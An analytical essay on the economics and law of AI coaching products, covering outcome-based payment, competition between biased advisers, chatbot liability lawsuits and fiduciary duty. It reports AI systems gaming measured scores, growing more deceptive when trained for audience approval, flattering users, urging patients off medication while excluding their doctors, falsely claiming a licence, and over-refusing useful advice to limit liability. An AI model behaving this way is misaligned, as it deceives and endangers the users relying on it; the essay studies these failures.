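Medicare, the American public health insurance programme for older and disabled people, is trying to pay directly for improvements in patients' health. In December 2025, its administrators announced ACCESS, a scheme planned to start in July 2026 and run for ten years. Participating organisations manage patients' long-term conditions using technology such as apps, wearable devices and remote coaching. They receive regular payments, but earn the full amount only if enough of their patients meet health targets.

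The targets depend on the condition, and for heart and metabolic problems they are based on measures such as blood pressure, cholesterol, weight and blood sugar. For joint and muscle pain, patients answer questions about their pain and what they can do. For depression and anxiety, they rate their own symptoms on standard questionnaires. A patient typically counts as a success if she reaches a healthy level or improves enough from where she started.

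A company paid this way doesn't gain from pleasant conversations that have no effect, which is a great advantage over the other models. But it can raise its income without helping people more, most easily by choosing clients who would have improved anyway.

Suppose a company that runs a job-search coach earns $300 for each client who has a job after six months. A recent graduate has an 80% chance of finding work alone and 85% with the coach, and costs $50 to serve. A man who has been unemployed for three years has a 10% chance alone and 40% with the coach, and costs $100 to serve. The coach raises the man's chance by 30 percentage points and the graduate's by only 5. But the company expects to make 0.85 × $300 − $50 = $205 from the graduate and 0.4 × $300 − $100 = $20 from the man, so it will advertise to graduates.

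The payer could instead predict each client's chance of finding work unaided and pay only for success beyond that. At $1,000 for each additional job, the company would break even on the graduate (0.05 × $1,000 − $50 = $0) and make $200 on the man. This is much better, but the company would then look for clients whose real chances are higher than the payer predicted. An AI that chats with applicants before they sign up would be good at finding them, since an applicant might mention that his cousin is about to offer him a job.

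Schemes that pay for improvement can also go wrong in how they set the starting point. An unusually high blood pressure reading will probably be followed by a lower one, so a scheme that pays for improvement from a single bad reading will pay for a lot of improvement that would have happened without coaching.

The other way to cheat is to improve the measurements without improving patients' health. A company can take blood pressure readings after patients have rested, or ask about their mood straight after a soothing conversation. A flattering coach can distort questionnaires especially easily. If it has spent weeks telling a depressed man that his exhaustion is normal for someone with his responsibilities, he may rate his symptoms as milder, and his doctor may then see no need for treatment. This can happen without anyone intending it, because a model trained on patients' scores will learn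 whatever improves them. Having someone else take the measurements, at times the company doesn't choose, would prevent some of this.

Even accurate measures miss some harms. A coach might help bring a patient's blood pressure down to the target while the treatment leaves her too dizzy to go out. Much personal advice also has no result that a contract could specify. Paying a relationship coach for every couple that stays together would be a mistake, because some couples should separate.

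### Competition between advisers with different biases

A user who suspects one coach of bias can ask another. Whether this helps is a separate question from how each company charges. Klein and Leffler showed in a model that price competition can leave sellers with too little profit to protect, but competition between advisers may also expose what each would prefer to withhold. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) analyzes mathematically when it does. The paper considers a user who consults several AI systems whose makers all want something slightly different from what she wants, and shows that she can still do as well as she would with one adviser that fully shared her interests.

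In one example, a doctor consults several medical AIs, each sponsored by a drug company. Every sponsor wants patients to get well but also wants the doctor to prescribe its own drugs. The companies compete for the same sales, so when the doctor averages their interests, the biases cancel and only the interest in good treatment remains.

The general condition allows for a weighted average. Let u(a, y) be the benefit to the user of taking action a when the facts are y, and let U₁, U₂ and so on be the benefits to the providers. There must be weights w₁, w₂ and so on, none of them negative and adding up to 1, and a constant c, such that

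|w₁U₁(a, y) + w₂U₂(a, y) + … + c − u(a, y)| ≤ ε

for every action and every state of the facts. In words, some mix of the providers' interests matches the user's to within a small error ε. No single provider has to be close.

In an equilibrium, no provider can do better by changing only its own system's answers. Let V be the benefit the user could expect from a single adviser that shared her interests completely. If such an adviser could communicate the best action to her, then by the theorem she can expect at least V − 2ε in every equilibrium.

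Suppose the bookkeeper must choose between two accounting courses, A and B, and is equally likely to be better off with either. She consults two coaches. Company A earns a commission on course A and company B on course B. Each company also cares to some extent about how well she does. Their benefits, in points, are:

| Better course | Course she takes | Her benefit | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
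| A | A | 7 | 10 | 4 |
| A | B | 3 | 0 | 6 |
| B | A | 3 | 6 | 0 |
| B | B | 7 | 4 | 10 |

Each company does better when she takes its own course, regardless of which course is best for her. If she could consult only company A's coach, it would always recommend course A, and she could expect 5 points, no better than guessing. But in every row, the average of the two companies' benefits equals hers, so ε is zero.

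Suppose both coaches give her useless advice and she takes course A. She can expect 5 points, company A 8 and company B 2. If company B made its coach completely honest, she would take the better course every time and get 7 points. Company B would get 4 points half the time and 10 the other half, or 7 on average. It would gain 5 points by being honest, so useless advice from both can't be an equilibrium.

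The proof of the theorem generalises this. If the user is doing worse than she could, her benefit would rise by the same amount whichever provider became honest. Because her benefit is an average of the providers' benefits, the average provider would gain too. At least one provider would therefore gain by switching to honesty, so the situation wasn't an equilibrium.

### When every adviser has the same bias

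The argument fails if the providers are biased in the same direction. Suppose the bookkeeper now has to choose between taking a course and applying for jobs straight away. The right choice is worth 7 points to her and the wrong one 3, and there is a 60% chance that a course is right. Each company gets the same number of points as she does, plus 5 if she takes any course, perhaps because they share a commission from the same training firm.

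If neither coach tells her anything useful, she takes a course and can expect 0.6 × 7 + 0.4 × 3 = 5.4 points, which leaves each company with 10.4. If one company made its coach honest, she would get 7 points but would take a course only 60% of the time. That company would then get 7 + 0.6 × 5 = 10, less than 10.4, so neither company has a reason to make its coach honest. If both coaches were already honest, neither company could gain by making only its own coach uninformative, so competition allows good advice here but doesn't guarantee it. Every mix of the two companies' interests approximates hers with an error of at least 2.5, so the theorem guarantees her only 7 − 2 × 2.5 = 2 points, less than she would get without any advice.

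Coaching AI from different companies might share at least one bias, towards agreeing with the user. Companies that depend on renewals or visits gain when users feel pleased and come back, and Conlon and Schwardmann found that every company's models leaned towards what the user already thought. If a bookkeeper asks three assistants whether her manager is a bully, all three will have only her side of the story, and the companies that make them will all have some reason to want her to enjoy the answer.

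Collina and colleagues offer some evidence that a mix of AI systems can come close to a person's views. They had a language model judge 1,000 ethical scenarios, treated its verdicts as the user's, and created up to 100 imperfect providers by rewording its instructions. The best mix matched the user substantially better than any single provider. They found the same with film ratings, and with opinion polls where they compared real people's answers with AI models' answers. But rewording instructions produces mostly accidental errors, which tend to cancel out, unlike errors that come from an interest in keeping customers.

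The theorem also makes strong assumptions about the user. She must know how each provider has set up its system to respond and draw the correct conclusions from its answers. The model assumes that providers care only about what she finally does, not how long she talks to them first. A company that sells ads or charges by the message may earn more from the conversation than from her decision.

### Competing for approval

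*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) examines what happens to language models when developers train them to win over the same audience. Two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, wrote sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about real news stories. A model wrote two versions of each text, and 20 simulated people, played by GPT-4o-mini, commented on both and chose one. The researchers then trained the model on the versions that most of these people preferred. In a variant, they also trained it to predict the comments. They instructed the models to be truthful throughout.

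The variant with comments produced these results:

| Task | Model | Share of contests won against the untrained model | Misleading content before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
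| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

"Misleading content" means product misrepresentation in the sales task and disinformation in the other two, as judged by GPT-4o. In one case, a pitch for a watch case gained the phrase "soft and flexible silicone material", although the product description never mentioned silicone. Real people also preferred the trained Llama's sales pitches, in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%).

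The paper's abstract makes the trade-off between sales and honesty look simpler than it was. It pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training methods. The 14.0% is a relative increase, from 2.28% of pitches to 2.60%, or about three more in every thousand. Qwen's pitches became more misleading but hardly won more often, while Llama's social media posts became more popular and less misleading. Across all the measures, including populist rhetoric and encouragement of unsafe behaviour, misconduct increased in nine out of ten cases, so the general pattern is fairly consistent even where the increases are small.

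One would also expect this result from the set-up. The simulated customers never received the watch case, so they couldn't discover that it wasn't silicone, return it or warn anyone. The chance of tracing a harm, discussed earlier, was therefore zero. Sellers of personal advice face fewer unhappy customers than sellers of real watch cases, because people often can't judge the advice they have bought. El and Zou's experiment may therefore be closer to the market for coaching than to the market for electronics.

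The two papers are compatible. The providers that Collina and colleagues describe want the user to do different things, so each can gain by exposing the others. In El and Zou's experiment, both competitors want the audience's approval, and inventing a detail can help either of them win it. Competition should therefore help the bookkeeper more when she asks which course to buy than when she asks who was right in a quarrel.

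### Comparing coaches before choosing one

Few people will put every question to several coaches, and Collina and colleagues also analyse a user who picks just one. She works out how well she would do with each provider across all the problems she expects to have, then uses only the best. If some mix of the providers' interests is still close to hers, she does nearly as well in equilibrium as with a perfectly aligned adviser, because each provider has to serve her well to be chosen.

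A customer choosing between AI coaches needs to know how much each one would help her, but from a free trial of a week or two she will mostly learn how much she enjoys talking to it. An employer or insurer could measure the benefit better by randomly assigning 3,000 people to three coaches, checking their health and earnings a year later, and giving the contract to the coach whose users had done best. However, an employer might not count an employee's move to a better job elsewhere as a success.

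## Legal liability and regulation

An individual user can't test a coaching AI the way an employer can, but she can sue over harmful advice. If the advice costs her $1,000 and a court orders the company to repay all of it, the company has as much reason as she does to prevent the next such loss. Regulators can create a similar incentive with fines, or can require precautions in advance. Neither liability nor regulation depends on whether users enjoyed the advice, so in principle the law can discourage flattery that the market rewards.

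### How high damages would have to be

Ordinary damages equal the harm, which gives a company the right incentive only if every victim collects. Polinsky and Shavell (1998), in *Punitive Damages*, argue that to deter harm, courts should ordinarily award more than this if, and only if, the company has a significant chance of escaping liability. Suppose that people trace only a share d of harms to the product, and that everyone who does so wins in court. If each harm is worth H, the award should be

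damages = H / d

The company then expects to pay d × H / d = H for each harm it causes, as it would if every victim collected. If the harm is $1,000 and d is 5%, the award is $20,000 per case, made up of $1,000 in compensation and $19,000 in punitive damages.

In the earlier example of a company with 100,000 users, harmful advice cost 1,000 people $1,000 each, 50 of them traced the harm, and prevention cost $150,000. Ordinary damages would total $50,000, less than the cost of prevention. If the company instead owed $20,000 per case, it would owe $1 million, the same amount its users had lost, and would have a financial reason to spend the $150,000.

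The share of harms for which a company pays damages, d, is smaller than the share that people trace, because a victim must also find a lawyer and win. If people traced 5% of harms and one in ten of them won damages, d would be 0.5%, and the award for a $1,000 loss would have to be $200,000 for the company's expected payment to equal the loss. American courts would rarely allow that. The Supreme Court said in 2003 that few punitive awards much above nine times the compensation would be constitutional, although it left room for higher ratios when an injury is hard to detect.

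The rule also works worst where it is most needed, for harms that users rarely trace to the coach. A user who ends up in hospital after a coach tells her to stop her heart medicine will probably work out why, so ordinary damages are close to the right amount. For flattery, d may be almost zero, so the correct award would be enormous, but hardly anyone would sue for it.

Courts would also have to estimate d, the share of victims who trace their harm to the company. If a court multiplied damages by 20 for a kind of harm that every victim traces, the company would pay 20 times the value of the harm, and might withhold useful advice to avoid that risk.

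### When liability is worth its cost

Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability*, note that it takes more than a dollar in legal expenses, on average, to get a dollar to the victim of a product accident. They conclude that product liability is often not worth having where market forces and regulation are already fairly strong, as they are for many widely sold products, but that it may be desirable where both are weak.

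Coaching AI doesn't fit neatly into either group. The National Eating Disorders Association withdrew Tessa within a day of receiving screenshots of its advice, without a lawsuit, so a threat of damages would have added little. Market pressure is much weaker when users like the advice that harms them, so Polinsky and Shavell's doubts about liability apply less to flattery. But someone has to notice the harm before anyone can sue or complain.

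The legal expenses also depend on how clear the law is. If the company in the example knew that a court would award $20,000 a case, it would spend $150,000 on prevention, and there would be few cases to fight over. Legal expenses rise when nobody knows what the courts will require, which is roughly the situation for companies that build chatbots today.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

An early legal test involved a companion app rather than a coaching app. In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, the maker of Character.AI, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide. According to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*, Garcia alleged that the app was designed to manipulate users like him, with characters that misrepresented themselves as real people and even as lovers.

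The company asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that its chatbot was a service rather than a product and that the First Amendment protects users' right to receive what the chatbot writes. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims go ahead. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) explains that she treated the chatbot as a product because the claims concerned specific design features. She agreed that the company could rely on its users' free-speech rights, but the Free Speech Center reports that she was "not prepared" to hold that a chatbot's output is speech "at this stage".

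A judge deciding whether to dismiss a case assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true and asks whether they would support a claim. Conway therefore made no finding about what caused Sewell's death. No court will now make one in this case, because Character.AI agreed in January 2026 to settle five families' lawsuits, including Garcia's. The parties did not immediately publish the terms.

Her ruling treats the app as a product only for claims about defects in the app, "rather than ideas or expressions within the app". A plaintiff can plausibly describe sycophancy as a design feature, since it appears in thousands of replies to millions of people, but the advice to send the same CV to sixty employers looks much more like an idea. The job seeker who followed it also lost only time and earnings, and American product liability law usually doesn't cover purely financial losses.

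Lawyers disagree about how much Conway settled. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* describes the product question as still open after her ruling, which seems to conflict with the wording of the order. Either way, one trial judge's decision doesn't bind other courts.

### Raine v. OpenAI and the coordinated cases

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California who had begun using ChatGPT for homework, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI that August, alleging that ChatGPT expressed empathy for his suicidal thoughts, encouraged him to share more of them, discouraged him from talking to people close to him and eventually helped him plan his death.

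OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the teenager's death. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) reports its defence that the chatbot directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told it of suicidal thoughts going back several years before he used it. Even if these claims are correct, they don't settle the matter, because a chatbot could repeatedly recommend help and still do harm in the rest of the conversation, and bad advice may do the most harm to people already at risk.

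In February 2026, a judge grouped Raine with 11 other cases against OpenAI, as the Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026) records. He left out a thirteenth, which some counts include, because he had no sign that its lawyers had given proper notice. One of the 12 plaintiffs is Allan Brooks, who had emailed OpenAI's support team without success. Of the first eight cases, five involve deaths and two involve minors, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026).

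The lawyers who asked for the grouping set out what the first eight cases have in common. They allege that OpenAI released ChatGPT without reasonable testing or warnings, and that it designed the product to make people psychologically dependent. They point to these features:

- a memory that stores intimate personal details
- human-like mannerisms that convey empathy
- heightened sycophancy
- persistence in drawing users into longer exchanges
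- availability at any hour, which lets it take the place of other people

Several of these features also make a coach useful. The bookkeeper needs a coach that remembers her plan from day to day, and she may only have time to talk at midnight. In many design-defect cases, the plaintiff must show that the company could feasibly have made the product safer. National Law Review suggests that this may be difficult with language models, because no programmer wrote the harmful reply. Even the developers often can't explain why a model produced particular words, as Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in 2025.

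This difficulty seems smaller for flattery than for most faults. In April 2025, OpenAI returned to a less sycophantic version of GPT-4o within days, so it would have trouble arguing that nobody could have built one. It would be harder to show which design change would have prevented one bad answer about a medicine.

OpenAI could also argue that ChatGPT is a service rather than a product. It describes ChatGPT as a "software-based service", and some courts have dismissed product liability claims against Facebook because they considered it more like a service. AI companies may also rely on Section 230, an American law that protects online services from claims over what other people publish on them. That defence looks weaker for a chatbot, which writes its own replies, than for a social network, but courts have not settled the question.

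The judge who grouped the cases did not rule on any of the claims and paused the cases until another judge took over. According to Mondaq's article from earlier this year, the court in Raine had not decided whether OpenAI owed the family a duty of care, whether ChatGPT was defective, or whether it caused the death. None of the 12 cases appears to have reached a verdict by December 2026.

### Medical advice, outsiders and the states

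The newest lawsuits involve advice closer to ordinary coaching. EconoTimes' *Parents Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Helped Daughter Stop Epilepsy Drug* (2026) describes a complaint that Bowen Wan's parents filed on 27 October. Wan, 31, had learned that Amazon was eliminating her job. She thought her epilepsy drug was affecting her speech and wanted to speak more fluently in interviews. Her parents allege that GPT-4o gave her a plan for stopping the drug in about 25 days, advised her not to tell her doctor and praised her for declining a blood test. She died in February, and a medical examiner attributed her death to epilepsy.

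The allegations closely resemble the example of the bookkeeper and her heart medicine, and even such a dramatic harm can be hard to prove. The drug's label warns that stopping abruptly may increase seizures and calls for reducing the dose in stages over at least two weeks. The speed of the plan may therefore matter less than the allegation that ChatGPT kept her doctor out of it. Her parents will have to show that the plan contributed to her death. OpenAI called the case heartbreaking and said she had used an older version of ChatGPT that is no longer available.

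In another suit, reported in Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*, a pastor alleges that ChatGPT's inaccurate advice, often mixed with spiritual guidance, led him to put off treatment until he had a massive pulmonary embolism, a blocked artery in the lungs. He could trace the harm because it ended in an emergency. But a man whose anaemia goes undiagnosed for a few years after similar advice might never think of suing.

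People who never used the product are also suing. One federal case concerns a victim of a 2025 shooting at Florida State University. In another, the plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT played a part when a man killed his mother and himself. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports that in April a judge refused to dismiss or pause that case. He ruled that it could proceed alongside related cases in state court, but did not decide whether ChatGPT was to blame.

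These cases matter because people harmed by advice given to someone else can't put pressure on the company by cancelling a subscription, but they can sue. But lawsuits work mainly for deaths and serious injuries. If a user cuts off his brother on an AI coach's advice, the brother loses an important relationship, and courts seldom compensate that kind of loss.

State governments can sue without waiting for each victim to trace a harm to the product. The eight states that sued OpenAI on 14 October mainly accuse it of falsely claiming that its products were safe, as Bernard and Hendrix explain. Florida had already sued over similar concerns in June. The October complaints cite dangerous medical advice and encouragement of delusions, as well as poor tax advice and damage to people's critical thinking. The eight states present sycophancy and imitation of human emotion as evidence that OpenAI was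 trying to increase engagement and build dependence.

If a state can win by showing that a company misled the public, the company may have to pay for harm that no individual user noticed. This could strengthen the incentive to prevent harmful advice more than higher damages in private cases would. However, no court has yet ruled on whether the states' accusations are true, and a company could respond by making more modest safety claims without changing its product.

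### The rules that reach coaching

Lawmakers have written some rules for chatbots, while older rules cover some coaching products by accident.

California's SB 243, which took effect in January 2026, applies to companion chatbots. It defines these as AI systems that give human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs, including by keeping up a relationship over many conversations. A coach with a personality and a long memory might qualify, although the law excludes bots used only for purposes such as customer service or productivity. Operators must tell users that they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person could think otherwise, and must maintain a protocol for dealing with users' suicidal thoughts. They must also provide further protections for minors, such as reminders to take a break. Someone injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation,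 whichever is greater, so it can be worth suing over a small loss.

In August 2025, Illinois banned companies from offering therapy through AI unless a licensed professional provides the service, with fines of up to $10,000 per violation. Therapists may still use AI for paperwork and, with conditions, for other support, but they may not let it make treatment decisions on its own or talk to clients as a therapist would. The law exempts self-help materials that don't claim to offer therapy, so whether it covers a product depends largely on how the company describes it.

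In September 2025, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, ordered seven companies to explain how their companion chatbots affect children and teenagers. It asked the companies, which included OpenAI, Meta, Alphabet and Character Technologies, how they test for harm and make money from engagement. The inquiry collects information and doesn't impose penalties, but the answers could show which measures companies use when deciding what to release. De Freitas, who studied how companion apps respond when users say goodbye, told the Harvard Gazette (*Got emotional wellness app?*) that manipulative techniques might already fall under the FTC's authority over deception.

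American medical-device rules depend on what the maker says a product is for. Software sold to diagnose or treat a disease is generally a medical device, and its maker may have to show regulators that it is safe and effective. Software that encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to disease is exempt. A company can therefore sell a "sleep coach" without the evidence it would need to sell a treatment for insomnia, even if the two give the same advice. De Freitas points out that claims such as "may help reduce stress" can attract people with mental health problems, and that some people use wellness apps as therapists regardless of how the apps are labeled.

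The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive is due to apply to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. It explicitly counts software, including AI, as a product. A victim must show that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the company was careless. If the victim has a plausible case, a court can order the company to hand over evidence. When the technology makes proof excessively difficult, the court can presume a defect or a causal link that seems likely. The company can't escape liability with a disclaimer in its contract.

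The directive provides for compensation but not punitive damages. In terms of Polinsky and Shavell's formula, it is meant to raise d, the probability that the company is held liable, rather than the award. This is sensible for a product whose inner workings only the maker can inspect, but the victim still has to suspect that the product caused the harm.

In Europe, claims over harmful advice may face a further obstacle. Under the old directive, the EU's highest court ruled in 2021 that printing a harmful health tip did not make a newspaper a defective product. The new directive's preamble likewise says that information is not a product. A company might argue that its chatbot worked perfectly and merely supplied bad information. Judge Conway drew a similar distinction between an app and the ideas in it.

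| Rule | Harms it covers | Harms it misses |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 243 | Suicide and self-harm, mistaking a chatbot for a person, and sexual material shown to minors | Bad career, money or relationship advice, and flattery in general |
| Illinois's therapy law | Treatment by an AI without a licensed professional | Advice from products that don't offer therapy |
| The FTC inquiry | Possible harm to children and teenagers from companion chatbots | Harm to adults, and any harm that needs a penalty to stop it |
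| US medical-device rules | Unsafe or ineffective software sold to diagnose or treat disease | The same advice sold as wellness |
| The EU directive | Death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property or data | Lost earnings without an injury, broken relationships and ordinary unhappiness |

Almost none of these rules protect the bookkeeper who spends a year complaining to an agreeable coach. She is an adult, she knows she is talking to an AI, and her coach never mentions therapy or self-harm. The directive does not cover loneliness or a missed job. She might have a claim in Europe if she became clinically depressed, but she would have to persuade a court that the coach probably caused the depression.

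### Characters posing as therapists

Restrictions on how a product may be used work only if companies enforce them. Character.AI forbids users from creating characters that give medical advice, but Hengesbach and Winters (2026) easily found such characters for *No license required*, a report by the U.S. PIRG Education Fund and the Consumer Federation of America. They chose five of the most-used generic therapist and psychiatrist characters. One researcher exchanged roughly 100 to 200 messages with each, playing an adult with anxiety and depression who was unhappy with an antidepressant and a psychiatrist.

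All five characters used flattering language, and two eventually produced plans for coming off the drug. When the user first suggested stopping, one "therapist" asked about side effects and whether the doctor knew, but fifteen messages later it praised the user's bravery. It then gave a schedule for lowering the dose, and when the user mentioned that the user's psychiatrist recommended the drug, it replied, "Forget the professional advice for a moment." The "psychiatrist" character resisted for longer but also gave in.

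Both characters would have passed a test of only their first answers. OpenAI has acknowledged the same weakness in its own models, saying in August 2025 that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. A regulator assessing a coaching AI will need to test it over many messages with a persistent user.

One character also falsely claimed to hold a licence, and all five promised the user that the conversation was confidential, although the company's terms let it use and commercialise what people write. A line at the bottom of the screen told users to treat everything as fiction. A second notice, saying that the character was not a licensed professional, disappeared once the conversation began.

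One researcher held only five conversations and pushed them towards a known danger, so the results can't establish how often this happens. They also may not apply to a purpose-built coach, because Character.AI presents itself as entertainment. But they show that a disclaimer can appear on the same screen as the advice it disclaims.

### Refusals and disclaimers

A common objection to liability is that it would make companies cautious without improving their advice. Doctors who fear lawsuits may order tests that patients don't need, and a coaching company could protect itself even more easily by refusing to answer or by adding a warning.

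A company that had to pay for all the harm from its advice might withhold advice that helps users overall, because it receives only a small part of the benefit. Suppose 1,000 people ask a coach about a minor health problem. Good advice is worth $100 to each of 990 people, but even a careful answer leads the other ten to lose $2,000 each. Together the users gain $99,000 and lose $20,000, so they are $79,000 better off if the coach answers. But the company earns only $5 from each answer, or $5,000 in all, so it would refuse to answer if it had to cover the $20,000 in losses.

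A negligence rule gives companies less reason to withhold advice. A company pays damages only if its advice fell below a reasonable standard, so it owes nothing for a competent answer that turns out badly. But courts make mistakes, and a company that can't predict them may still prefer to refuse, because a user has almost no chance of winning damages for a refusal.

The civil liberties group FIRE raises a related worry about free speech in the Garcia case. Its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) argues that the threat of lawsuits would push developers to stop their chatbots from discussing some ideas. Character.AI's lawyers also warned of a "chilling effect" on the industry. These are arguments by interested parties rather than measurements, but the incentive they describe is real.

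Too much caution could do considerable harm. In the medical study by Wu and colleagues, doing nothing was riskier than following the advice of any of the AI models, and most of the models' severe errors were omissions. A company that responded to lawsuits by having its coach say less could therefore avoid mistakes that people sue over while making more omissions that they don't notice.

Disclaimers are less harmful than refusals, but there is little evidence that they protect anyone except the company. Most people in the British trial followed the chatbot's personal advice despite a warning. The trial had no group without a warning for comparison, so the warning may still have had some effect.

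The evidence on how companies respond to legal pressure is mixed. Character.AI barred under-18s from open-ended conversations in November 2025, after several families had sued. The company restricted access rather than improving the advice, though that may be the right response when the users are children and the product is a companion. De Freitas told the Harvard Gazette that companies often give little thought to safeguards until something very bad happens, and then deal with the problem somewhat more thoroughly.

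OpenAI faces far more lawsuits but still offers personal advice, and it expanded ChatGPT's health features in 2026 while the cases over GPT-4o were awaiting trial. Nobody seems to have measured whether lawsuits have made chatbots refuse more questions, or whether the answers they still give have improved. Researchers could find out by asking successive versions of a product the same health and relationship questions and having experts grade the advice and the refusals.

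## A duty of loyalty to the user

A user who sues over harmful advice has to show that it hurt her. People who rely on lawyers, doctors and trustees have further protection, because these professionals owe a fiduciary duty to put the interests of the people they serve first. The law places this duty on some people who have discretion over another person's interests. Its core is loyalty, which limits what an adviser may do under a conflict of interest, even if nobody can show that the advice was bad. Applied to coaching AI, the duty could cover flattery that users enjoy and never link to their problems.

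*Fiduciary Principles in AI* (Boine, 2023) illustrates the difference with the American retailer Target, which had worked out from its data which customers were pregnant. These customers disliked coupons that revealed this, so Target hid them among irrelevant ones, such as coupons for wine glasses. A duty of loyalty would forbid this because Target used what it knew about its customers for its own advantage, while a duty to avoid causing injury wouldn't, because nobody was injured.

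### An adviser who had harmed nobody

In 1960, Capital Gains Research Bureau sold a monthly investment newsletter to about 5,000 subscribers. Six times that year, the firm bought shares, recommended them soon afterwards as a long-term investment, and sold its own at a profit when the price rose. It didn't tell subscribers it was doing this. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American investment firms, asked for a court order requiring the firm to disclose the practice. Two lower courts refused because the SEC had not shown that the firm intended to injure its clients or that they had lost money.

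In *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Capital Gains Research Bureau, Inc* (1963), the US Supreme Court held that the SEC could get an order making the firm disclose its trading in the stocks it recommended without proving that the firm had meant to harm its clients or had harmed them. The firm could not avoid the order by showing that it sincerely believed in its recommendations. The Court drew on an earlier study in which investment advisers had worried about subconscious bias. An adviser who profits from a recommendation may come to favour it without noticing, and his clients can't tell whether he has.

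The same reasoning applies to a company that trains its coach on what keeps people subscribing. Its engineers may sincerely believe that the coach gives good advice, as OpenAI's may have in April 2025, and still have released the version that made the most money.

Regulators can sometimes also take away what a firm earned by breaking the rules. Cadigan, Shah and Skey (2026) report in *Supreme Court Rejects Investor Loss Requirement for SEC Disgorgement* that in June the Supreme Court unanimously allowed the SEC to recover unjust profits without proving that investors lost money. The ruling concerns securities, but a similar power over coaching AI would change the company's incentives.

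In the earlier example of a company with 100,000 users, prevention would have cost $150,000 a year, including $100,000 in extra revenue from the pleasing advice. The company did nothing because it expected to lose only $100,000 from traced harm. Let s be the chance that a regulator makes it hand over the extra revenue. Doing nothing now costs

$100,000 + s × $100,000

so the company acts if s is above 50%. A regulator could find the conflict in the company's own records, so s might be high even when few users notice any harm. But if nobody traced any harm at all, even certain recovery would cost the company only $100,000, and it would still do nothing. Taking back a profit removes the reward for disloyalty without adding a penalty.

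### Lange's argument

The law does not currently impose fiduciary duties on conversational AI, as Erickson (2026), in *Who Does Your AI Work For?*, points out. Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, argues that developers nevertheless owe them, as moral duties that should shape how companies organise themselves. His argument has four premises:

1. Developers have discretion over interests that are central to users' lives, such as their mental health, judgment and time. They decide how the AI behaves, what it remembers and when it intervenes.
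2. Users are vulnerable to these decisions. They can't inspect the training or the tests, and being free to leave doesn't protect them from harm they can't see.
3. Users come to rely on the developer as they share more about themselves and adapt the product to their needs.
4. The developer has undertaken to act in the user's interest, because it designed a product that seems attentive and concerned for her.

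The first three aren't enough by themselves, and the fourth is also needed. An employer has discretion over people who depend on it too, yet Lange accepts that it isn't their fiduciary. When a coach remembers the bookkeeper's interview and says it wants things to go well for her, it invites her to trust that someone is looking after her interests. Lange writes that fiduciary law typically treats such undertakings as binding even if the contract disclaims them.

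A sceptic could answer that a friendly manner isn't a promise. A shop assistant may ask kindly about a customer's new flat while earning a commission on the sofa, and few customers think he works for them. A coach is different because the advice is the product, and the user returns for months and tells it things she would never tell a shop assistant. The promise seems clearest when a company sells its product as a coach, and less clear when a conversation with a general assistant turns personal.

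Lange sets a lower threshold. He judges the strength of an undertaking by what the product is for, how much personal information it invites and how long the company expects people to use it. In his view, a general assistant that someone has used for months and entrusted with personal details meets all three tests through ordinary use. If so, one company could owe fiduciary duties to hundreds of millions of people whose interests sometimes conflict, since a change to the model that helps most of them may harm a few. Lange leaves conflicts between users to later work.

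### A team paid by retention

Suppose the engineers who train the bookkeeper's coach each get a $5,000 bonus for every percentage point the renewal rate rises. They test a more agreeable version, and the rate rises from 90% to 92%. Each engineer will earn $10,000 if the company releases it.

Loyalty requires the company to use its control over the coach in the bookkeeper's interest and not to put its own interest ahead of hers. On Lange's account, the company breaches this duty if it releases the new version because of the gain in renewals, even if that version turns out to be good for her. He compares the company to a trustee who puts trust money into a business from which she personally profits. The trustee has done wrong even if the investment succeeds, because nobody can rely on a judgment made under that conflict of interest.

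Training the coach on whether users found suitable jobs would create no such conflict, because the engineers' interests would match the user's. Lange treats satisfaction ratings as an imperfect proxy, so relying on them is at first a matter of competence rather than loyalty. It becomes disloyal if the company knows that the ratings reward flattery but doesn't fix the problem because doing so would reduce engagement. Measures tied to renewals or revenue involve a conflict from the start.

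The duty of care requires competent, informed judgment, which includes finding out what a competent adviser would want to know. A user reading one reply at a time may not notice that she has grown more isolated over six months, but the company could see such patterns across thousands of users. If the company could look for them and doesn't, Lange considers it in breach even if it could not have prevented the harm. Under the SEC's *Commission Interpretation Regarding Standard of Conduct for Investment Advisers* (2019), a financial adviser in a continuing relationship must similarly, as a general rule, keep monitoring whether the advice still serves the client.

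To look for harm, a company has to read more of what users write, or have software read it. Lange acknowledges that this gives the company more power over users. He would let a company limit its monitoring to protect privacy, but not to avoid learning about harm. Independent reviewers would check its reasons and any claim that monitoring would cost too much.

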